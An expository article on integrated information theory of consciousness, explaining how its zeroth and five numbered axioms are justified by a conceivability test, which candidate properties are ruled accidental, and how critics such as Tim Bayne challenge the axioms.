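# How integrated information theory derives the properties of experience from its axioms and postulates

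## What does integrated information theory set out to explain?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a scientific theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in 2004 and has since developed with a large group of collaborators. The theory starts from properties that they think every experience must have, turns them into conditions on physical systems, and supplies a mathematical procedure for determining whether a system is conscious, how much, and in what way. The procedure yields a structure of causes and effects, which IIT identifies with the experience itself. In *Integrated information theory*, an assessment from outside Tononi's group, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) note that the theory still attracts both interest and controversy.

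### What counts as an experience

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa, et al., 2022) gives the example of someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees the white wall of the room, the bed, and their own body lying on it. The experience is the whole scene as it appears to that person at that moment, including the way the wall stretches to the left and right. A little earlier, there was nothing from that person's point of view. Philosophers describe this difference by saying that there is now "something it is like" to be that person.

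The word "experience" covers dreaming of a friend's face, imagining a melody and weighing a choice, as well as seeing what is really there. Tononi and Boly (2025) add in *Integrated Information Theory* that an experience need not include any notion of a self. "Consciousness" means nearly the same thing, but the *Glossary of IIT Terms* (Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) notes a small difference in use: a patient loses consciousness, whatever its content, whereas an experience is always of something specific.

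In IIT, an experience is a single snapshot, the shortest there is, as Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) specify in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*. Hearing a ten-second tune therefore takes many experiences. Each may contain a feeling of time passing, but Grasso and colleagues follow William James in distinguishing a feeling of succession from a succession of feelings. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) cited evidence that a sensory experience takes up to 100–200 milliseconds to form fully and that a single conscious moment lasts no more than two or three seconds.

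### Presence and quality

Two things about the bedroom need explaining. The first is why there is any experience now, when an hour ago the same brain was active and there was none. The second is why this experience feels white and spread out, rather than like a toothache or a piano chord. Answering one question would not answer the other. For example, a researcher could know for certain that a sleeper had begun to dream without knowing whether the dream was of a corridor or a song.

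In 2004, Tononi set out two main problems of consciousness, explaining its quantity and its quality. Brain activity alone cannot explain the quantity, because the brain stays highly active in dreamless sleep. The number of neurons and connections cannot explain it either, since some parts of the brain are rich in both and seem to contribute nothing to experience. The standard example is the cerebellum, at the back of the head.

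Tononi's own answer came from comparing a photodiode, a simple light sensor, with a person facing the same screen. The photodiode beeps when the screen lights up, and the person says "light" or "dark". Both distinguish light from dark, but presumably only the person sees anything. Tononi attributed this difference to how much each rules out. The photodiode has two possible states, so entering one yields one bit of information, the same as a coin toss. The person could have seen any frame of any film ever made, and seeing plain light excludes all of those.

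A huge repertoire of possible states is not enough for consciousness. The sensor chip of a one-megapixel camera, treated as a million on–off photodiodes, has two to the power of one million possible states, but nobody thinks it is conscious. Because no photodiode affects any other, the camera would perform exactly as before if the chip were cut into separate photodiodes, whereas disconnecting the parts of the brain that support consciousness from one another would be disastrous. Tononi concluded that a conscious system must have many possible states and also be causally integrated into a single whole, hence the name "integrated information".

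Both halves of this argument depend on the reader's intuition that photodiodes and cameras feel nothing. Later versions of the theory are based on axioms instead, and Tononi and Boly now warn that even widely shared intuitions may be a poor guide to what is conscious.

### The versions of the theory

In 1998, Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed that every experience is both unified and one of a vast number of possible experiences, and that the brain dynamics behind it should show the same combination. Barrett and colleagues date IIT proper from 2004, when Tononi first proposed a basis for consciousness that was meant to be sufficient as well as necessary. His 2004 paper used thought experiments and listed no axioms. Explicit axioms and postulates had appeared by Tononi's *Integrated information theory of consciousness* (2012), and Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi built version 3.0 on them in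 *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014). Version 4.0 appeared as a preprint and then, in October 2023, as a journal article by Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues. It added a new measure of information and an explicit calculation of how the parts of an experience's causal structure relate to one another. The most recent full statement is the overview that Tononi and Boly posted in October 2025 and have since revised. In the 2004 paper, capital Φ stood for the information lost when a system is cut in two at its weakest point; a modified version of that quantity is now written as small φ. Tononi also allowed conscious sets of elements to overlap in 2004, which the current version forbids.

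### Units, states and probabilities

All the versions describe physical systems in the same few terms. A *unit* is anything that an experimenter could in principle manipulate and observe, such as a neuron, a group of neurons or a logic gate. Each unit has a *state*, which in the simplest models is either ON or OFF, and units update their states in time steps. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, write the state of three units A, B and C as 100 when A is ON and the others are OFF. Tononi and Boly write the same state as Abc, with capitals for ON.

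Two units, A and B, have four possible joint states: AB, Ab, aB and ab. With n units there are 2ⁿ. A *subset* is any selection from the units, so A and B give three subsets (A alone, B alone, and the pair), and n units give 2ⁿ − 1, excluding the empty one. These numbers matter because the theory examines what every subset does, as well as the whole. None of these terms refers to cells or chemistry. Moon and Pae point out that this makes "Is this phone conscious?" a legitimate question.

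The theory describes the units' effects on one another using *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another. In an invented example, an experimenter repeatedly sets A to ON and finds that B is ON at the next step in 90 per cent of the trials. With A set to OFF, B is ON in only 30 per cent. The probability that B will be ON is then 0.9 given that A is ON and 0.3 given that A is OFF, and the difference reflects A's effect on B. The experimenter has to set A rather than just watch it, because a third unit driving both could make B follow A even if A had no effect on B.

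The same probabilities can be used to infer an earlier state from a later one. If B is ON now, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 that A was ON one step earlier, because IIT treats all possible earlier states as equally likely to begin with. Without knowing B's state, the probability would be 0.5. B's present state therefore changes the probabilities of its possible causes, just as A's present state changes the probabilities of its possible effects. IIT calls the ability to be affected and to produce effects *cause–effect power*, and defines physical existence as having this power.

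### The order of reasoning

The argument begins with introspection. The person in the bedroom attends to the experience and separates what it happens to contain, such as a white wall, from the properties every experience must have. IIT names five: every experience exists for its subject, is specific, is a single whole, has definite borders and has a structure.

IIT then turns each property into a requirement on a physical system's causes and effects. For example, the left side of the room does not appear separately from the right side, so the system behind the experience must have cause–effect power that cannot be reduced to the powers of separate parts. A researcher would search a brain, or any other system, for the set of units that meets these requirements, then work out what each subset of those units can cause, what could have caused it, and where these causes and effects overlap. IIT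 calls this "unfolding" the set's cause–effect structure.

The last step in the explanation is to compare the experience with the structure. The wall looks extended, so something in the structure has to correspond to that extendedness. The same goes for the white, the bed, and the body's being *on* the bed. According to IIT's identity claim, the structure will account for every feature of the experience with nothing added. In the *Integrated Information Theory Wiki*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2024) follow this explanation with two further stages, first testing it in humans and only then extending it to other beings.

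"Derivation" is a slightly loose term here, because the step from a property of experience to a requirement on a physical system is not a deduction. Albantakis and colleagues describe it as an "inference to a good explanation". Nobody has carried out the whole sequence for a brain, and Barrett and colleagues stress that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. The worked examples are idealized systems of a few units. Hendren and colleagues defend this choice in *Axioms & Postulates* (2024), arguing that small systems allow an exhaustive analysis.

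IIT's argument starts from experience and uses it to justify which physical quantities to compute. This order is easy to mistake because the computation itself starts from small units and builds upward, and Moon and Pae call IIT's analysis "bottom-up".

### Why not start from the brain?

Most research on consciousness starts from what scientists can observe. Researchers often record brain activity while people report what they see, and look for the activity that goes with the report. Another approach is to ask what consciousness does. Global workspace theory, a leading rival to IIT, treats consciousness as detecting information and broadcasting it across the brain.

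Tononi and Boly think that such work, however good, explains functions and leaves experience out. Neuroscience can describe how a brain recognizes a face or reaches a decision, but nothing in the description would lead anyone to suspect that an experience accompanied the process if they did not already know it from their own case. The philosopher David Chalmers named this the "hard problem" of explaining why physical processes come with experience at all. Barrett and colleagues describe IIT as addressing the problem backwards. The theory takes experience as given, and the question becomes what a physical system would have to be like to account for it.

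There are also practical reasons to want a theory of consciousness. The human brain has some 80 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and Hendren and colleagues argue that without guidance researchers have little idea which aspect of it to study. Researchers also can't correlate brain activity with reports when a patient can't give any. Tononi and Boly recall a behaviourally unresponsive patient who activated the same brain areas as healthy people when asked to imagine playing tennis or walking through her home, which was strong evidence that she was conscious. But some patients who are plainly conscious may fail the same test because it demands a good deal of thinking, so a doctor can conclude very little from a failure. To judge such cases, doctors need some account of what consciousness requires.

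Moon and Pae raise a difficulty with starting from experience. If consciousness depends on a system's internal causes and effects and not on its inputs and outputs, two systems could behave identically while only one of them was conscious, which makes it hard to see what consciousness is for or why it would have evolved. Tononi and Boly accept that this is possible. On evolution, they reply that an integrated network can fit more functions into the same number of units than a modular one, and that simple simulated creatures evolving in a rich environment tended to develop integrated networks. This is a fair reason to expect integrated brains, but it does not give experience a function of its own. On their account, selection for useful functions may simply "carry along" the richness of experience.

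### The zeroth axiom

The theory starts from the statement that experience exists. Albantakis and colleagues call this the zeroth axiom because it comes before the five numbered axioms, which describe what experience is like. They hold that it is immediate, because the person in the bedroom does not infer from evidence that they are having an experience. They also hold that it is irrefutable, because doubting that one is having an experience is itself an experience.

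This is close to Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* discusses it under the heading of the theory's Cartesian commitments. The zeroth axiom is more modest than Descartes's conclusion that a thinker exists, because it establishes only that the experience exists, and Tononi and Boly deny that there has to be a separate entity having it. The theory's wording comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on what it is like to be a bat, which made "what it is like" the usual way of defining consciousness, though B. A. Farrell and Timothy Sprigge had used the phrase before him.

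IIT goes much further than Descartes in another respect. He wanted a secure foundation for knowledge, while Tononi and Boly want one for ontology, the account of what exists. They argue that when a person loses consciousness, everything vanishes for that person, and that a universe without consciousness would not exist for anyone. They quote the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who compared such a world to "a play before empty benches". They conclude that experience is existence in the full sense, which they call intrinsic or absolute, and that rocks and stars exist in a relative sense, for the conscious beings who observe and manipulate them.

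The argument from doubt shows that anyone who wonders whether experience exists has to grant that it does, but not that an unobserved star exists in some lesser way. A reader can accept the zeroth axiom and still insist that existing differs from existing *for someone*. Tononi and Boly soften the contrast slightly by saying that relative existence is not fake, but they canneasily drop it because the later mathematics relies on it. When several overlapping sets of units could be the conscious one, IIT selects among them by the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". That principle requires existence to come in degrees. This idea is natural if existence in the full sense is consciousness, which can be greater or smaller, but it is quite hard to justify otherwise.

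## What makes a property of experience essential rather than accidental?

IIT uses the term "axiom" only for *essential* properties, which belong to every possible experience. An *accidental* property is one that some experiences have and others could lack. Whiteness is accidental because a person listening to music in the dark has an experience with no white in it. Sounds and pains are accidental for the same reason.

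### The conceivability test

IIT's proponents call a property of experience essential if an experience without it is inconceivable. A single conceivable exception makes the property accidental. They use this test because nobody can inspect every experience, so a survey could establish only that a property is common.

Tononi and Boly argue for each axiom in two parts. They first try to conceive of an exception, and find that the experience they have conceived has the property after all. They then describe what a true exception would have to be like, and find the description absurd. They argue the same way for the zeroth axiom, that experience exists. A person can conceive of experiencing nothing, but then there would be nothing it is like to be that person, so there would be no experience to serve as an exception. A true exception would have to be an experience that does not exist, which is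 inconceivable.

In IIT, an experience is conceivable if the idea of it involves no contradiction or absurdity, even if nobody can imagine what it would be like. Failing to imagine an exception therefore does not make a property essential. The reasoning resembles a proof by contradiction in mathematics. But a mathematician may adopt an axiom because it is a convenient starting point, whereas Tononi and Boly intend theirs to be true and invite readers to check them against their own experience.

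### The five axioms

*Intrinsicality* is the axiom that every experience exists for itself. When the person in the bedroom sees the room, the scene is there for that person, from within. An experience that was for someone else would still exist from that other person's perspective, so it would not be an exception. An exception would have to be an experience for no one, which Tononi and Boly find inconceivable.

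Existing *for* itself is different from existing *by* itself, so the axiom allows experience to depend on a brain and on the outside world. The axiom also does not require a sense of self. A musician absorbed in a solo may not think of themselves as the one playing, and someone just waking may not know for a moment who they are, or even whether they are human. IIT's proponents admit that such states are hard to examine because reflecting on them tends to restore the sense of self, which they compare to a refrigerator light that is on whenever someone opens the door to check.

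*Information* is the axiom that every experience is specific, or in the current wording, "it is this one". A person looking at a bedroom sees this scene and not some other. If they conceive of a different experience, such as looking at a garden, that experience is just as specific. An exception would have to be a generic experience, one that is neither this experience nor any other.

The information axiom treats even vague experiences as specific, though they can look like counterexamples. On this view, a person who stares at a blank wall with unfocused eyes experiences a specific hazy whiteness, and a spice has exactly the taste it has, whether or not the taster can name it. Albantakis (2022) warns in a commentary against "over-psychologizing" the axioms. Information in this sense does not require "access", roughly the ability to use or report what one experiences. This distinction answers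 the spice example, but it also makes the axiom quite modest, because an experience could satisfy it even if the person having it couldn't say anything precise about it.

*Integration* is the axiom that every experience is unitary, "a whole, irreducible to separate experiences". For example, a person sees the left and right sides of a room in a single experience. In *Integrated information theory*, an article in the online encyclopedia Scholarpedia, Tononi (2015) gives the example of seeing the word "BECAUSE" in the middle of a blank page, which is different from having one experience of "BE" and another of "CAUSE".

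Tononi and Boly look for an exception to the unity of experience by considering an unrelated flash and bang. Anyone who experiences both at once has a single experience, a "flashbang". The parts need not fit together well. When a film's sound is out of sync, the viewer notices the mismatch only because the voice and the closed mouth occur in the same experience. A true exception would be one experience whose left side belonged to one person and whose right side belonged to another, which is absurd.

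Split-brain surgery is a more difficult case. Tononi holds that consciousness splits into two streams when surgeons completely cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of roughly 200 million fibres that joins the two halves of the cortex. On this reading, the case is consistent with the integration axiom because each of the two experiences is a whole. The axiom applies to each experience and does not specify how many experiences one body can have.

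*Exclusion* is the axiom that every experience is definite. It is "this whole", with the contents it has, no less and no more. The visual field, for example, includes both sides of the room but not the region behind the head. A person at a keyboard may feel the keys and the pressure of the chair but not the concentration of oxygen in their blood. If they conceive of an experience that contains more or less, that experience is definite too. Tononi and Boly find it inconceivable that an experience could be indefinite, meaning that it is not all that it is.

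*Composition* is the axiom that every experience is structured. The person in the bedroom can distinguish a body, a hand and a book, and can see that the hand is attached to the body and lies on the book. IIT calls the components *phenomenal distinctions* and the ties between them *phenomenal relations*. Together they form a structure that "feels the way it feels". An experience arranged differently would still have a structure, so an exception to the axiom would have to be an experience that felt no way at all.

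Only some selections of contents form a component. We experience the book's shape, its blue cover and the letters of its title as belonging together, but not the bed and a shoe. By introspecting, we can divide the shape into lines, and a line into overlapping spots, but we can't go further. IIT's proponents infer that there are elementary distinctions and relations too fine for anyone to pick out.

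The apparent exceptions that are hardest for IIT to explain concern composition. Some meditators describe an experience of pure vastness with no objects or thoughts in it. The usual reply is that vastness still has a left and a right half, and many regions within them. An experience consisting only of the taste of grapefruit would also have parts, because that taste is sour, bitter and sweet at once. IIT's proponents concede that introspection cannot help with a single quality that has no parts, and argue that an experience becomes harder to conceive as its structure is stripped away. But by their own standard, a property is essential only if its absence is contradictory, not just hard to conceive. They have a better case that an experience with no content at all is absurd, but that supports only the claim that experience must have some content, whereas composition requires distinctions and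 relations.

### Telling the axioms apart

The axioms can look like repeated statements that an experience is what it is, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that they may seem trivial or overlapping in isolation. To distinguish them, Tononi and Boly coined the names self-ness, this-ness, one-ness, all-ness and thus-ness, in the order given above.

Exclusion specifies how much an experience contains, which integration alone cannot do. Integration means only that the bedroom experience is one whole. A view of only the left half of the room would also be one whole, and so would a wider view that included the wall behind the person's head. Exclusion adds that the person is having *this* whole experience, with this border.

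Information and exclusion are closer to each other, since both use the word "this". Information rules out a generic experience, such as seeing a colour that is no colour in particular. Exclusion rules out an experience with no fixed extent, such as one that contained only the left half of a room and also the entire room.

Composition concerns the arrangement inside the border. Suppose the book slides from under the person's hand to the foot of the bed. The body, hand and book are still in view, and the visual field has the same border, but the experience is different because the hand no longer lies on the book. Composition concerns the distinctions and relations that make each experience feel as it does, whereas information requires only that each be a specific one.

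The order of the axioms reflects these dependencies. An experience has to exist for someone before it can be a specific one, and it has to be one whole before anyone can ask which whole it is. The axiom about its internal structure comes last.

### The candidates that fail

In the published version of IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues considered ten other properties so common that they might seem essential, and concluded that none of them is. Tononi and Boly have since added an eleventh, reflectiveness, and given exceptions for most of the list.

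| Candidate | Why it might seem essential | Exception offered |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Experience typically has a spatial frame | An experience consisting only of a smell |
| Time | Experience usually seems to flow from past to future | Certain meditative or psychedelic states |
| Change | One experience usually passes into another | An experience that stays the same |
| Subject and object | Someone seems to be facing something | An experience without this division; no particular case |
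| Intentionality | Experiences are usually *about* something | Boredom |
| Sense of self | Many experiences refer to one's body or life story | Some meditative practices; absorption in an action film |
| Reflectiveness | People are often aware that they are experiencing something | Seeing a screen without thinking about it |
| Figure and ground | An object usually stands out from a background | None listed |
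| Situatedness | Experiences often belong to a time and place | None listed |
| Will | Experience offers the opportunity to act | None listed |
| Affect | Some mood often colours experience | An experience free of emotion; no particular case |

Boredom is a debatable exception, because people are often bored *with* something, such as a lecture, and the example needs a boredom directed at nothing in particular. The gaps in the last column are fairly easy to fill. A uniform white field has no figure standing out from a ground, and a person who wakes without knowing where or when they are has an experience that is not situated in the relevant sense. A dream in which the dreamer merely watches would presumably serve as the exception for will.

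Albantakis and colleagues go further and hold that, for each candidate property, people can actually have experiences that lack it, through dreaming, meditation or drugs. Meditators' reports of "pure presence", which Tononi and Boly describe as free of thought, sense of self and perceptual objects, would cover several rows of the table at once. These reports help, but the test requires only that the idea of such an experience be free of contradiction. The idea of a timeless state could meet that requirement even if a meditator misremembered being in one.

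### Why space and time are accidental

Space and time are the hardest properties to exclude from the axioms. A visual scene stretches out in front of the viewer, the body feels extended even in the dark, and events seem to flow from one moment to the next. Both properties would be axioms if the criterion were how often a property occurs in human life.

Unity counts as essential under the conceivability test, while space does not. A person who tries to conceive of an experience that is not unitary ends up with two experiences, each of them unitary, which confirms the axiom. But an experience without space is conceivable, perhaps a scent of lavender and nothing else, because the scent need not have a left side and a right side. IIT's proponents accept that it may be almost impossible to imagine smelling lavender with no sense of one's body or surroundings, but maintain that this doesn't matter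 as long as the idea is not absurd.

They make the same argument about time. The candidate axiom concerns an experience's feeling of flow, not its duration by the clock, and IIT treats that feeling as one content among others. To pass IIT's test, critics who want to add an axiom of time would therefore have to show that the idea of an experience without this feeling is contradictory, not just that time pervades human experience.

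Because extension is classified as accidental, IIT has to explain it by how a particular substrate is organized, using only the five postulates. If extension were essential, IIT would need a further postulate, and every conscious system would need some physical counterpart of space. Tononi and Boly think densely connected grids of units can account for extension. They add that much of the posterior and central cortex is grid-like, which would explain why human experience is nearly always spatial even though experience in general need not be. IIT's proponents regard this explanation as a further sign that space needs no axiom, but they base the classification on the conceivability test. They are right to do so, because otherwise they could classify any awkward property as accidental by promising to explain it later.

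### Is the list complete?

Albantakis and colleagues take the five axioms to be complete, meaning that experience has no other essential properties. IIT uses this claim to argue that its physical requirements are sufficient for consciousness as well as necessary. The requirements are held to be necessary because every conceivable experience must have all five properties. The argument for sufficiency is that an experience could lack any other property, so no further physical property can be required.

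Suppose that affect were essential after all, and that the idea of an experience without any mood were absurd. A system could then meet all five of IIT's requirements but have no physical counterpart of mood, and IIT would wrongly count it as conscious. This possibility matters for some of the theory's actual conclusions. In 2015, Tononi accepted that a large two-dimensional grid of suitable elements could be highly conscious while every element was off and the grid had no inputs or outputs. A reader who thinks that experience must involve will or affect can reject that conclusion by adding a sixth axiom, without disputing the other five.

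The argument that IIT's axioms are complete relies on testing other candidate properties and eliminating each one. Albantakis and colleagues end their list of candidates with "among others", and elimination cannot rule out a property that nobody has thought of yet. Completeness is therefore less certain than the individual axioms, even if each axiom is as certain as IIT's proponents believe.

The conceivability test is also not enough to establish sufficiency. A complete list of the properties all experiences share would show what a conscious system cannot lack, but not that every system meeting the matching physical requirements is conscious, unless those requirements fully capture those properties. Tononi and Boly acknowledge that denying a postulate, unlike denying an axiom, leads to no absurdity. For example, a physical system that is not integrated is conceivable. The postulates therefore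 need support from something other than the conceivability test.

### How the criteria and the list have changed

In 2015, Tononi required axioms to be about experience itself and to meet five further criteria. Each axiom had to be *evident*, meaning immediately given without derivation or proof, and *essential*, meaning that it applied to all of his experiences. Together, the axioms had to be *complete*, leaving out no other essential property, and *consistent*, leading to no contradiction. They also had to be *independent*, so that none could be derived from another.

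Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, name only two criteria: the axioms should be irrefutably true of every conceivable experience, and they should be complete. The first criterion implies that the axioms are consistent, because properties that are all true of the same experience cannot contradict one another. It does not imply that they are independent. Albantakis and colleagues still hold that each axiom "spells out an essential property in its own right", but they add that the axioms properly characterize experience only when considered together, which is compatible with some overlap between them.

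An "essential" property used to be one that was true of all of one person's experiences, and now it must be true of every conceivable experience. This claim is much stronger, which is why the test now relies on conceivability. Tononi can learn what his own experiences have been like through introspection, but to learn what any experience would have to be like, he also needs an argument that the alternatives are absurd.

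IIT's proponents used to describe its axioms as evident, but now describe them as irrefutable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describing the older list, explains that these properties are called axioms because the theory's proponents take them to be obviously true. Proponents now accept that seeing an axiom may take some effort, since a property present in every experience is easy to overlook. They hold only that anyone who doubts an axiom will end up confirming it. According to the Brains blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, the philosopher Tim Bayne argues that each axiom either fails to be self-evidently essential or fails to constrain a theory. The newer standard is less exposed to the first complaint, since a truth can be irrefutable without being obvious. But Tononi and Boly promise confirmation only to readers who properly understand the axioms, so when a reader rejects one, it can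 be hard to tell whether the axiom is mistaken or the reader has misunderstood it.

The list of axioms has also changed. In 2015 it consisted of intrinsic existence, composition, information, integration, and exclusion. "Intrinsic existence" combined two claims, that experience exists and that it exists from its own perspective, independently of outside observers. The current theory makes the first claim the zeroth axiom and the second the axiom of intrinsicality. This is an improvement, because the argument from doubt supports only the first claim, and showing that every experience must be *for* someone takes a further argument.

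Composition has moved from second place to last. The older information axiom described an experience as a specific set of distinctions, so composition had to come before it. Information now requires only that an experience be "this one", so composition can come later. The new order also matches the calculation, in which the first four postulates identify the conscious set of units and the fifth unfolds its structure.

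The wording of the information axiom has changed most often. In IIT 3.0, Oizumi and colleagues held that an experience is what it is because of how it differs from alternative experiences. In 2015, Tononi kept the contrast and counted the absence of a bird or a bicycle as part of what made a bedroom scene specific. But comparing an experience with its alternatives means thinking about experiences one is not having, and someone could suppose without contradiction that no others were possible. IIT now treats difference from other experiences as a consequence of the axiom. In the 2022 preprint of IIT 4.0, an experience was specific because "it is the way it is"; for example, the wall is a wall and is white. The 2023 journal version changed this to "it is this one" and added "feels the way it feels" to the composition axiom.

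In 2015, Tononi's exclusion axiom included the claim that each experience flows at a particular speed, covering perhaps a hundred milliseconds rather than a few milliseconds or several hours. The current axiom mentions only the border of the experience, and the choice of time scale now belongs to the physical side of the theory. The old claim would fit badly with the present list of accidental properties, because an experience without any feeling of flow could not flow at a particular speed.

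Tononi and Boly write that the axioms "do not arise in a vacuum" and result from an attempt to explain consciousness well. The revisions to the axioms make it harder to believe that introspection alone settled the list. They are not evidence against the axioms by themselves, because an irrefutable truth may take several attempts to put into words.

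## Are the axioms beyond doubt?

Bayne, in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* (2018), makes the most detailed case that the axioms are open to doubt. He requires an axiom to be self-evidently true of every possible subject, including newborns, other species and machines, because IIT's proponents want the theory to cover them all. It must also place a real constraint on theories of consciousness. Bayne argues that each axiom fails at least one of these requirements. Usually an axiom is safe on a cautious reading that rules nothing out, but becomes open to dispute when read boldly enough to constrain theories.

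Bayne was discussing the older wording of the axioms, so some of his objections now apply differently.

### Existence and intrinsicality

The old axiom of "intrinsic existence" has two readings. The first is that consciousness is real and not an illusion. Illusionists would reject even this, but Bayne grants it for the sake of argument. He objects that any theory that tries to explain consciousness already assumes it exists, so the axiom can't help anyone choose between theories.

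On the second reading, whether and how a thing is conscious depends only on the thing itself. This would be a real constraint, because it conflicts with externalism, the view that a person's experience depends partly on their history or surroundings. If externalism is true, two identical brains with different pasts could have different experiences. Bayne thinks externalism is controversial but not self-evidently wrong, so its denial can't be an axiom.

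An externalist can accept the current axiom of intrinsicality, that an experience exists *for* its subject. This wording is harder to doubt than the older one, which ruled externalism out. Externalism now conflicts instead with the matching postulate, which requires a system to have causes and effects within itself.

### Is everything "the way it is"?

Bayne's objection to the information axiom is that every toaster and every hamster is also the particular way it is. He looks for a more substantial claim in Tononi's earlier writings and finds three candidates:

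- A creature's level of consciousness depends on how many things it can tell apart. This is about levels of consciousness, so it does not describe a property that all experiences share.
- Nobody can have one conscious content without the capacity for many others. But people with achromatopsia, who can't experience colour, can still see that a screen is light. Someone defending the claim would have to specify which other contents are necessary, and why.
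- The content of a conscious state depends entirely on its relations to the system's other states. Two people could then share one content only if they shared all of them, which Bayne finds deeply implausible.

The current wording of the information axiom, "it is this one", avoids all three problems but not the toaster objection, because the phrase is also true of every toaster. Albantakis (2022), in *To be or to know?*, accepts that any property true of every experience must be basic. This is a fair reply, because an essential property of experience may also belong to other things. But a property that everything has can't help distinguish conscious systems from unconscious ones, so the information postulate has to add that the system itself selects a specific cause and a specific effect.

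### Unity and the divided brain

Bayne also considers three readings of integration. The first is that the contents of an experience always combine into something more than a list, as letters combine into a word. People with associative agnosia are an exception, because they see the parts and features of an object but can't put them together. Birdsong and a dull pain in the calves don't combine in this way either when someone experiences both at once. The second reading is that no part of an experience could exist without the rest. If so, two people in different moods could never have the same experience of a shape, though researchers routinely assume that they can. The third is that no experience is built out of simpler experiences. Bayne has defended a restricted version of this, but he doubts that we can tell by introspection whether the sight of a room and a background mood are two experiences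 joined together or two aspects of one.

IIT's proponents now mean something weaker by integration than any of these. On their view, the birdsong and the pain belong together, as the flash and the bang do, simply because the person has both in one experience. When a scene doesn't seem unified to someone with agnosia, that too happens within an experience. This deals with the counterexamples, but the integration axiom is now quite close to the claim that one experience is one experience.

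Split-brain patients don't contradict an axiom this weak, because it allows one body to have two experiences. They might refute the "unity thesis" that Bayne discusses in the *Symposium on Bayne*, which holds that all of a subject's experiences at a given time belong to a single experience. That depends on whether a patient with two streams of consciousness counts as one subject.

A stranger possibility is that two experiences partly overlap. Suppose each half of a divided brain had its own visual scene, but both experiences included the very same feeling of anxiety. Each experience would be a whole, so integration would hold. Tononi and Boly rely on exclusion to rule out any such "superposition of consciousnesses".

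### Vague contents and uncertain borders

Bayne asks whether a "definite" experience can have vague contents. If it can, the exclusion axiom claims only that some things are definitely in an experience and others are definitely not, which every theory accepts. If it can't, the axiom is controversial. In his example, the experience of seeing a striped tiger might represent the tiger as having exactly 78 visible stripes, but more plausibly it leaves the number open.

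Bayne argues that an experience of a tiger can leave the number of stripes open. IIT's proponents treat such cases like tasting a spice without being able to name it, where the experience is specific even though the taster can't fully describe it. Similarly, someone looking at the Milky Way sees a particular array of lights, though they could never count them. This reply works for the tiger even if Bayne is right, because an experience can be specific without settling the number of stripes. A blurred photograph of a tiger is a definite pattern of ink, but nobody can read an exact number of stripes off it.

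The claim that experience has definite borders is harder to defend. Suppose a person notices the hum of a refrigerator only when it stops. Was the hum part of their experience a moment earlier? Bayne thinks some contents may be neither definitely present nor definitely absent, just as some people are neither definitely tall nor definitely short. Tononi and Boly find it inconceivable that an experience could be "not all it is". But someone who is unsure about the hum can agree that the experience is all it is and still think there is no fact about whether the hum belongs to it.

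Barrett and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to IIT, raise a different problem in their 2026 review. They explain exclusion as the claim that when an experience exists, no experiences with more or less content exist alongside it. They find this assumption reasonable but note that, unlike the other axioms, it is "not obvious from introspection". They are right. The person in the bedroom can tell that their experience includes both sides of the room, but not whether a second, smaller experience of the left side alone also exists for itself, because the room would look the same to them either way.

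The theory needs this stronger claim to justify excluding every set of units that overlaps the conscious one. The safe version of the axiom, that an experience contains what it contains, would not be enough.

### Experience without parts

The composition axiom is questionable for similar reasons. Ordinary adult experience has many contents, but Bayne doubts that the same must be true of newborns, meditators, simple organisms or machines. Even if every experience did have many contents, the axiom would not constrain theories much, since they all accept that experience contains differences and disagree only about what kind and how they arise.

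Bayne also points to a tension within IIT. In 2008 Tononi wrote that even a photodiode with two states is "not completely unconscious". The philosopher Colin Klein, replying to Bayne in the symposium, thinks such a photodiode would violate composition. He adds that it would also violate integration, because it has no components to integrate.

Tononi and Boly now say that very small systems are not conscious "in any meaningful way". They compare such a system to a temperature of −270 °C, which is slightly above absolute zero but not warm. This makes the photodiode less of a problem for the theory, but an axiom must still hold for every experience, including very faint ones.

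Barrett and colleagues offer a better solution, reading IIT as requiring only that an experience have at least one component. The mathematics allows this, because a relation can hold between the cause and the effect of a single distinction. A photodiode's experience might then have just enough structure to satisfy composition. But composition would then be a very weak requirement, which is odd given Tononi and Boly's claim that every experience, even one of pure darkness and silence, must be "immensely rich".

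An experience with no content would still be an exception. IIT's proponents reply that experience is *what* it is like to be someone, and that without content there is no "what". A meditator might object that bare awareness was the content. IIT's proponents could count that awareness as the one component, but they would then have to either give up the claim that every experience is rich or argue that the awareness had parts the meditator didn't notice.

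### Can each person check for themselves?

Bayne treats disagreement among thoughtful researchers as evidence that a claim is not self-evident. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch replies in the symposium that IIT's axioms only have to be self-evident *on introspection*. Externalists mostly base their view on something other than introspection, such as wanting consciousness to fit with the rest of science. People can also misjudge their own experience, so an axiom could be self-evident on introspection and still have critics.

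IIT's official answer is that anyone who examines their own experience and tries to doubt an axiom will end up confirming it. But if people can misjudge their experience, IIT's proponents need some way to show that they haven't misjudged their own. Mørch suggests using experiments. If a postulate does well in tests on people who can report what they experience, this supports the introspective judgement behind it. The axiom then helps to justify applying the postulate to unresponsive patients, distant species and machines, where there are no trustworthy reports to test it against. Barrett and colleagues similarly write that brain-stimulation experiments "give validation" to the information and integration axioms, though they add that the results arguably fit rival theories as well.

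This seems a sensible way to do science, but an axiom that needs experimental support is not beyond doubt. Garrett Mindt, commenting on the symposium, accepts this and proposes calling the axioms "defeasible characteristics" while leaving the approach otherwise largely unchanged.

Bayne replies to Mørch that introspection has a limited scope. It tells a person what their experience is like now. It might also tell them what their own experience must always be like, and perhaps even what all human experience must be like. But he doesn't see how it could reveal what every possible experience must be like. Humans may be unusual among conscious beings. Their experience might always be unified, for example, while that of octopuses and other cephalopods is not.

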